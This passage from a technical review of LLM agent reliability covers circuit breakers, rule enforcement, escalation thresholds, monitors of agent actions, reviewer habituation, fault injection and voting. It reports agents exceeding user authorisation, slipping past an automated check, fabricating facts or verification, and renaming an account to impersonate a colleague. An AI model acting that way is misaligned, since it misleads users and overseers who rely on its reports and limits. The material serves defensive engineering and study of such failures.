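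A budget covers one run, but when the payment service breaks down, hundreds of runs may be calling it. A circuit breaker is software, shared by all of them, that stops calls to a failing tool. It has three states, named after an electrical circuit:

- Closed: calls go through as normal, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: the breaker rejects every call at once, without contacting the tool.
- Half-open: after a pause, the breaker lets a test call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

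AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* suggests opening the breaker when half of all calls fail within 60 seconds, or after five timeouts in a row, and sending a test call after 30 seconds. The test call should be harmless, such as looking up an old payment. An open breaker also makes the end state clearer, because a refund request that it rejects was never sent, so the run has definitely failed and can safely start again later.

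AWS calls such circuit breakers the most effective single control against cascading failures, but gives no measurements. They work only for failures that produce a signal. If the payment service returns success codes without paying anyone, the breaker stays closed and lets calls continue.

AWS also recommends a chain of fallbacks, from the main tool to a backup, then a reduced service and finally a person. For payments, though, a backup company won't recognise the first company's idempotency key, so the harness should switch only after confirming that the first refund failed.

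### Enforced limits and rules in a prompt

A shop can write "never refund more than the original charge" in the agent's instructions, but this only makes a forbidden refund less likely. Software that checks every refund against the rule blocks a forbidden one whatever the model outputs. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in a prompt "Pretty Please" requests and recommends enforcing a rule in software whenever it is precise enough.

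Including rules in the prompt reduces violations. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) used test episodes designed to elicit violations, and Claude Sonnet 5 broke a policy in more than 98% of them when the prompt omitted the policy and in 13% to 15% when the prompt included it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found a smaller effect, with violations in risky cases falling from 95.3% to 40.7%. With the rules in the prompt, the rate in that study ranged from 25% to 85% across models, and some rules depended on facts that weren't in the prompt. Both tests contain far more situations that invite violations than ordinary work does, so they don't show how often a refund agent would break its rules.

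Having a second model check an agent's actions does not guarantee that a rule is enforced, because the second model can miss violations. In *AgentPolicyForge*, general-purpose models that checked each proposed action missed 10% to 17% of the violations, and a guard trained for the task missed about 8%.

Checks written in ordinary code can be exact. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four such checks to an airline test in which the tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. Each check compares the proposed call with the database and allows it or rejects it with a reason. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and its chance of passing a task five times in a row rose from 8% to 26%. With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team didn't repeat that test.

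Almost all of the gain came from the check on whether a passenger could cancel a reservation, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The check on baggage allowances blocked 42 calls, 40 of them legitimate. A bug in the code that enforces a rule causes the same error every time. Extra checks brought no improvement in a retail test whose tools already enforced their own rules.

Developers also have to decide what happens when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call proceed, but a shop would probably prefer to hold a refund, because a late refund costs less than a wrong one. Developers need to limit the agent's credentials too, since PocketOS lost its database through a token that allowed more than its owner realised.

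Blocking an action doesn't complete the task. In one airline task, the agent ran into the same rejection repeatedly and failed all five attempts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an explicit stopping rule for repeated rejections. An automated check reviews the coding agent's riskier actions, and after it rejects three in a row or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

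Software can compare a refund with the original charge, but engineers can't code rules that depend on whether a customer's story is believable.

### SHIELDA's exceptions and handlers

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, tried to match every common agent failure with a planned response. They compiled 36 types of exception from 55 earlier studies and grouped them by where they arise into 12 categories, such as the goal, the memory, a tool or another agent. They also recorded whether each type occurs during planning, execution or both.

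Each response combines an immediate remedy, a decision about whether to continue, skip the step or abort, and a way to repair the state (nothing, rollback or compensation). The catalogue contains 48 of these combinations. Four examples are:

| Exception | Immediate remedy | Then | State repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | Ask the user to clarify | Abort | None |
| Failed tool call | Retry with growing waits | Continue | None |
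| Click on the wrong button | Escalate to a person | Skip | Compensate |
| Error spreading between steps | Abort the chain of tasks | Abort | Roll back |

The combinations are useful because they make developers decide about repair as well as retries. But the catalogue's standard response to a failed tool call, including a timeout, is to retry without repairing anything. This is unsafe for a refund without an idempotency key, because the retry could issue the refund twice. The catalogue also counts problems such as invented facts as exceptions. These raise no signal, so the system needs a way to detect them before SHIELDA can respond.

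Zhou and colleagues tested the design on one case. A coding agent had to add a reviewer to a proposed change, and it planned to do so by editing a protected automation file. GitHub, which hosted the code, refused the edit. Retrying couldn't help, so the procedure traced the file's name back to the agent's plan, added a rule against editing such files and asked for a new plan, which worked. The team wrote the original request to provoke this mistake and carried out part of the procedure by hand. The catalogue had no type for a denied permission, so they classified the refusal as a protocol mismatch.

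### When to ask a person

An agent should ask for help when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of a review. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $200 on average, including fees and staff time, and a clerk's review costs $5. If the agent acts alone with a probability p of being right, the expected cost is $200 × (1 − p). Asking is cheaper when

200 × (1 − p) > 5, or p < 0.975

So the agent should escalate whenever its chance of success is below 97.5%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that the best threshold is 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost, provided the estimates of p are accurate. For a mistake that costs $10, the threshold falls to 50%. If a mistake costs less than $5, asking is never worthwhile.

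This calculation assumes that the clerk is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives the threshold for a reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes, which is the reviewer's accuracy minus the same ratio of costs. If the clerk is right 97% of the time, the agent should escalate when its own probability of being right is below 94.5%.

Wrong estimates can cost more than the reviews. In an example with 1,000 requests, 800 are routine and have a 99.5% success rate, while 200 are unclear and have a 90% success rate. The table is based on a clerk who makes no mistakes.

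| Agent's estimates | Requests it escalates | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate: 99.5% for routine, 90% for unclear | 200 | $1,800 |
| Too high for unclear requests: 98% | None | $4,800 |
| Too low for routine requests: 96.5% | All | $5,000 |
| 97.6% for every request | None | $4,800 |

The estimate in the last row is correct on average, but it has no discrimination, so the agent pays out on every unclear request.

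Real models have the same problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict human decisions, such as loan approvals, and then choose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it. They inferred each model's confidence by comparing these choices with the ones it made when the prompt stated how accurate a prediction would be. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%. But for particular groups of cases, the estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high.

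The models' willingness to escalate also varied for no obvious reason. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its decisions when its accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano escalated half when its accuracy was 91%. If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%, so GPT-5-nano would escalate too often and GPT-5-mini too rarely. Telling GPT-5-mini about the costs and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%.

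Fine-tuning another model to do the cost calculation made its choices almost perfect, but only when the prompt stated the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. The harness can easily do the arithmetic, so the hard part is estimating p. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a separate model for this in content moderation and sets the threshold on cases held back from training. A shop could try the same with refunds its clerks have already checked.

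### The case for real-time detection

An agent asks for help only when it detects that something may be wrong. In September 2025, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* called for automated monitors that watch an agent as it works, flag unusual behaviour, and either stop the run or alert a person. The nonprofit argues that an agent's actions can cause harm directly, so a review afterwards may come too late.

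Partnership on AI proposes stronger monitoring when the stakes are higher, when actions are harder to reverse, and when the agent has more freedom, for example to choose its own tools or keep memories between sessions. A shop could let an agent summarise complaints with little supervision, check each refund before it goes out, and require a person for any deletion of records. Partnership on AI also wants checks before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single check catches everything.

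The report relies on experience from safety-critical industries and doesn't measure the benefit for agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later provided some evidence by comparing coding sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

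### False alarms

Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring an agent can cost as much as running it, and that a badly adjusted monitor can overwhelm people with alarms or miss serious failures. Anthropic found that its automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

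Because dangerous actions are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If the shop's agent makes 3,000 tool calls a week and six are dangerous, a check with these error rates would catch five of them and raise about 12 false alarms. A faster version of the check missed 6.6% of dangerous actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. It would raise about 250 false alarms a week and catch, on average, less than one more dangerous call.

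If false alarms occur independently in 0.4% of calls, a run of 500 calls has an 87% chance of at least one. Anthropic's harness therefore returns the rejection to the agent instead of ending the run, and the agent usually finds another way.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

People who see too many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would reject a dangerous one. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

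The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command without making its effects clear.

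Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Over the same months, approval of code written by people fell. Reviewers may have become careless, but the agents may also have improved, and the study did not directly measure code quality.

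Tired reviewers also change the escalation threshold. If a clerk catches only a share c of wrong refunds, a $5 review is worthwhile only when 200 × c × (1 − p) is more than 5. At the testers' early catch rate of 17%, that means escalating when p is below 85%, but at 5% the threshold falls to 50%. These rates come from coding, not refunds, but they illustrate how sending a clerk every slightly doubtful case can tire the clerk so much that many of the reviews are no longer worth $5.

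Asking users fewer, larger questions may work better. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although some of those rejections may only reflect a different preference. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Passi and Singh point out that users need to see what the agent has done to interrupt it at the right moment.

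## Tests of the techniques: injected faults, voting and controls

Engineers who add retries, checkpoints and approval prompts to an agent still have to find out which failures these measures stop. Real outages are too irregular to serve as tests, so engineers cause faults on purpose, a technique called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) traces its use from individual programs to chaos engineering, in which engineers inject controlled faults into live services.

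To test the lamp agent, an engineer would put a layer of software between the harness and the payment service. On a chosen call, this layer might hold back the reply, return an error, or change $80 to $60. The engineer would then compare the shop's accounts with those from a run without the fault. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults and marks each one in the trace, so that nobody mistakes it for a natural fault.

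*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that longer tasks face more faults if the test software gives every call the same chance of failing. If that chance is 20%, a run with three tool calls has a 49% chance of at least one fault, and a run with ten has an 89% chance.

### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) varies how many times an agent must repeat a task (k), how heavily the instructions are reworded (ε), and how often injected faults make tools fail (λ). For each combination, it measures pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Gupta calls the results a reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ).

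The experiments used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. An attempt succeeded if the simulated database ended in the right state. Light rewording substituted synonyms and changed date formats and the order of the instructions, while medium rewording added irrelevant details and corrections partway through. At the medium fault level, about 17.5% of tool calls timed out, hit a request limit, or returned partial, stale or oddly formatted data. Gupta ran each task twice per setting with two models from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, for 1,280 runs in total.

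Medium rewording lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, and adding tool faults lowered it further, to about 84%. In a separate test of individual fault types, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with only timeouts and 93.75% with only request limits, a difference of four runs out of 80. Agents sometimes abandoned a task when they hit a request limit, although waiting would have solved the problem.

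Gupta also compared two agent loops. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, much like the basic loop. Reflexion adds a step in which the model writes a critique of a failed attempt before trying again. The simpler ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), compared with 35 of 52 (67%) for Reflexion. With medium rewording, ReAct succeeded in 90.0% of runs and Reflexion in 86.3%.

Gupta concludes that simpler loops are more robust and that self-reflection may make faults worse. The evidence is weak: the gap under rewording is only three runs out of 80, and the gap in recoveries could easily be chance. Kaynar and colleagues also found that reflection alone does not make recovery reliable. A model that rereads its own reasoning gets no new information about whether a payment went through. Kaynar and colleagues based their own recovery method on what the tools had returned.

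A recovery step can also damage a run that would otherwise have succeeded. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) measures this by comparing outcomes with and without the intervention from the same starting state. This gives separate counts of the runs rescued and the runs spoiled, whereas an average success rate would show only the difference between them. Developers can use the two counts to learn when to intervene.

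### Faults with and without an error message

Many of ReliabilityBench's faults produce an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared such faults with faults that return plausible wrong values. In each of 24 tasks, the test software either made one call fail visibly or changed the call's result, for example by shifting a number by 20% to 60%. The study tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1.

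Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a visible error and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected the faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, partly because the simulated services produced their own errors. Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference. Reasoning models reported fewer problems than ordinary models from the same family, but changed their plans more often and recovered about as often.

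The study also shows why fault tests need a baseline. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a run without the fault, but two runs without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Of the four fault types, only removing a tool clearly lowered this rate, to 39.9%. Without the baseline, ordinary variation between runs would have looked like an effect of the other faults.

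### Where errors enter a run

Testers put the injected faults in the tools. To find out where errors start on their own, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, 88 from the Who&When benchmark and seven from the MAST collection. Claude read each run in full and completed a 38-field form. The form recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, the step where the failure became visible, any evidence against the error, how the agents responded, and which safeguards could have caught it.

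The team illustrates the method with a run from another benchmark. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. The method traces the failure to the decision to rename the account, long before the repeated waiting. A rule against changing accounts could have prevented the renaming, and a limit on repeated waiting would have ended the run sooner. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account with the wrong name.

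In the Who&When runs, the earliest error typically came 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the errors were wrong decisions by an agent that had enough information. In another 26%, an agent made up a fact, a result or a check, and in 11% it misread or dropped something it had been shown. The first error was in a tool, its interface or an outside system in only eight runs.

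The agents often had enough evidence to correct themselves. In 68 runs (72%), something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of these no agent acted on it. One reviewing agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but not the mistaken belief behind it, so the problem returned.

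### Which controls could reach the errors

For each run, Claude listed the safeguards that could have both detected the error and acted on it, and marked the most direct one. The main results were:

| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% | 11 |
| Goals and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
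| Checking beliefs against the outside world | 43% | 17 |
| Rule that stops stalled runs | 40% | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Rules enforced on individual actions | 32% | 3 |
| Tests of the result | 21% | 8 |
| Checkpoints | 1% | 0 |

Checkpoints probably score so low because they don't detect errors. If something else had detected the error, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the mistake was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the team thinks the restored agent would have repeated it. This agrees with the AgentRewind tests, where returning to an earlier state without a summary of the failed attempt was worse than carrying on.

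A search of the text of all 184 Who&When runs found that in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the lead agent and ended its work. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark labels an agent other than the lead as responsible for the failure in 21 of them. Researchers who test failure-attribution tools on these runs are therefore partly rewarding them for blaming an agent when the harness supplied the answer.

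Unlike that finding, the others depend on Claude's judgment. No person checked a sample of the forms for agreement, though the earliest error Claude identified was within one step of the human-marked decisive step in 59% of the Who&When runs. Claude also knew that the runs had failed, which makes contradictions easier to spot than they would be during the work. The team didn't rerun the agents with any safeguard in place, so the table shows only where a safeguard might help. A real reviewer would miss some of the errors it could catch, like the model judges that missed most false reports of success.

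The study included only failures, so it also can't show how often these safeguards would interrupt a run that would have succeeded. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so those runs provide almost no evidence about duplicate payments, compensation or staged actions.

### Majority voting

Another safeguard is redundancy, in which several runs attempt the same task and the harness takes the majority answer. If three independent runs are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

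0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

This gain applies to agent A in the earlier example, which has a 90% chance of success on every request. Agent B, which always fails on the same tenth of requests, stays at 90% because all three of its votes are wrong on those requests. Voting lowers the success rate on a request that an agent usually gets wrong. If each run has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong runs all give the same answer, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

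Real agents fall between these cases. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, model the overlap by assuming that in a share ρ of cases all the runs succeed or fail together:

error after voting = (1 − ρ) × error with independent runs + ρ × p

If the error rate of a single run, p, is 10% and ρ is 0.5, three votes give an error rate of 6.4%, compared with 2.8% if the errors were independent.

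Patel and colleagues' system splits a job into small tasks and gives each one to five inexpensive models. It groups answers with the same meaning and chooses one from the largest group. If agreement is too weak, it does up to eight more runs. Patel and colleagues claim that this reduces the error rate per task from 5% to 3.4 per million, the Six Sigma standard from manufacturing.

At that rate, an error would occur about once in 294,000 tasks, so measuring it would take a very large test. The team instead derives the figure in an appendix from the formula for 13 independent runs, but that formula gives about one error per million. The figure also depends heavily on the runs being independent, and the team reports a correlation of 0.08 between models from different families. With that correlation and a 5% error rate, their own formula allows about 4,000 errors per million, over a thousand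 times the rate they claim.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), four models each answered 200 questions ten times, using tools to search and read documents. Taking the majority of three answers raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.5 for GPT-5 and 0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. In earlier research on models that reasoned without tools, voting added 5 to 17 points.

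Mehta's explanation is that an early mistake, such as a poor first search, can commit an agent to the wrong path, and that repeated runs often make the same mistake. Claude made 61% of its errors on questions where its runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. Llama made 25% of its errors on such questions, which may be why it gained most from voting. Using different models might help more, although models from different companies can share blind spots too.

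Voting works better on small steps that can be checked separately. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a system that completed a million-step task by detecting errors and voting on each small part. Handling a complaint is harder to divide this way, because a misunderstanding at the start affects everything that follows.

Redundancy can also mean giving information more than one route through a team. In about 29,000 runs with faulty messages between agents, *When Messages Go Wrong* found that flat teams succeeded 53% of the time, while chains and hierarchies succeeded about 3%, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The flat structure preserved information that would otherwise have been lost. But extra connections can also help a false claim spread, so the better structure depends on whether lost information or false claims are the more common problem.

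### Disagreement as a warning

In Mehta's tests, disagreement between runs was more useful than the majority answer. When an agent answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose to 87–88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, a gain of 6 to 14 percentage points over a single run. Under this rule, the agents answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Gemini's accuracy rose by just over one point.

Suppose the shop's agent performed as Claude did in this test. Acting alone on 1,000 requests, it would make about 185 mistakes. If it acted only when three runs agreed, it would handle 618 requests, with about 75 mistakes, and pass the other 382 to a clerk. That would still be too many mistakes for unattended refunds, and the extra runs would roughly triple the cost of running the model.

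Disagreement also predicted failure better than the models' stated confidence. On 100 questions, its discrimination score was between 0.65 and 0.74 for the three models tested, while stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55, about the same as guessing. Disagreement and failure are linked partly because hard questions cause both. When Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link disappeared for Claude but not for the other three models. Engineers who only want to know which answers to check can use disagreement even if difficulty explains the link.

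Checking for disagreement between runs doesn't catch mistakes that an agent makes consistently. On 5.5% to 10% of all questions, depending on the model, the runs took nearly the same steps and the majority answer was marked wrong. Some of these answers were right but worded differently from the answer key.

Counting votes also ignores whether the votes rest on the same evidence. If three reviewers all read the same outdated order record, their agreement adds little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment on automated payment approval that compared counting votes with counting independent sources. At the same level of safety, the source-counting rule wrongly blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%.

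### Voting on actions

Voting on actions is harder than voting on answers because a rejected action may already have changed something. If three runs each refund the $80 lamp, the customer receives $240 before the votes are counted. The harness therefore has to collect three proposed actions, choose one, and carry it out once. Because each proposal depends on the result of the previous action, the harness must either hold a vote before every action or give each run its own simulated copy of the shop.

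Runs that share live data aren't independent either. Mehta's questions used a fixed set of documents, and Mehta warns that a database changed by earlier runs would violate the method's assumptions. If the first run refunds the lamp, the second may disagree with it because it finds the refund and correctly reports that no money is due.

Proposed actions can also be hard to compare. Two refund requests match if the item and amount match, but two emails may differ in a single phrase that matters, such as "approved" instead of "under review". Voting at every step can combine parts of incompatible plans, such as a refund from one and a replacement lamp from another. Voting is safest for a narrow decision made before the action, such as whether the returned item qualifies for a refund.

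### Better models or better infrastructure

Engineers disagree about whether these failures come mainly from the model or from the software around it. Pathak argues in *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models* that most production problems result from missing infrastructure. In one example, a network fault garbles the reply to an agent that looks for insecure software packages. The agent treats the reply as valid and reports security problems that don't exist. Pathak blames the software for not checking the reply, since the model reasoned correctly from the data it received.

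Pathak recommends checking the format of every tool's output, classifying errors, saving a checkpoint after each call, limiting the number of steps, and asking a person to confirm irreversible actions. Pathak's examples are composites of situations seen in production, and the paper does not report how common those situations are.

The opposing argument is that infrastructure can't supply judgment the model lacks. A format check, for example, can't determine which of two orders a customer means.

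Several results support Pathak. Without any change to the model, idempotency keys prevented most duplicate actions, and checking before retrying raised the success rate in one set of tests. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) classified failure reports from 1,774 public tool projects and injected a similar mixture of tool faults while agents worked on 25 tasks. The average completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its normal score than one with 20 billion. The agent framework seemed to matter more than model size, though the team calls this evidence suggestive.

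This test was severe because 91% of the faults in the mixture were permanent, and neither a retry nor a better model can repair a tool that stays broken. In the Princeton tests, where retries may have cleared most faults, most agents kept nearly all their accuracy. Iannillo and colleagues compared only two models from one family, so their result doesn't show that newer or much stronger models would fail in the same way.

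Other results better support the argument about judgment. In the 95 failed runs, wrong decisions made with adequate information were five times as common as errors that began in a tool or outside system. Kraishan's wrong values had the correct format, so Pathak's check for garbled replies would have accepted them. The small gains from voting also suggest that running a model repeatedly can't give it knowledge it lacks.

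None of these studies can show whether most production failures come from infrastructure. Iannillo and colleagues injected faults only into tools, and the 95 failed runs involved almost no outside systems where a payment could go wrong. The model and the infrastructure also overlap. An independent reviewer is part of the infrastructure but adds another model's judgment, and Pathak's request for human confirmation adds a person's. A more direct test would rerun each failure in a representative sample from production twice, once with a stronger model in the same harness and once with the same model in a better harness.
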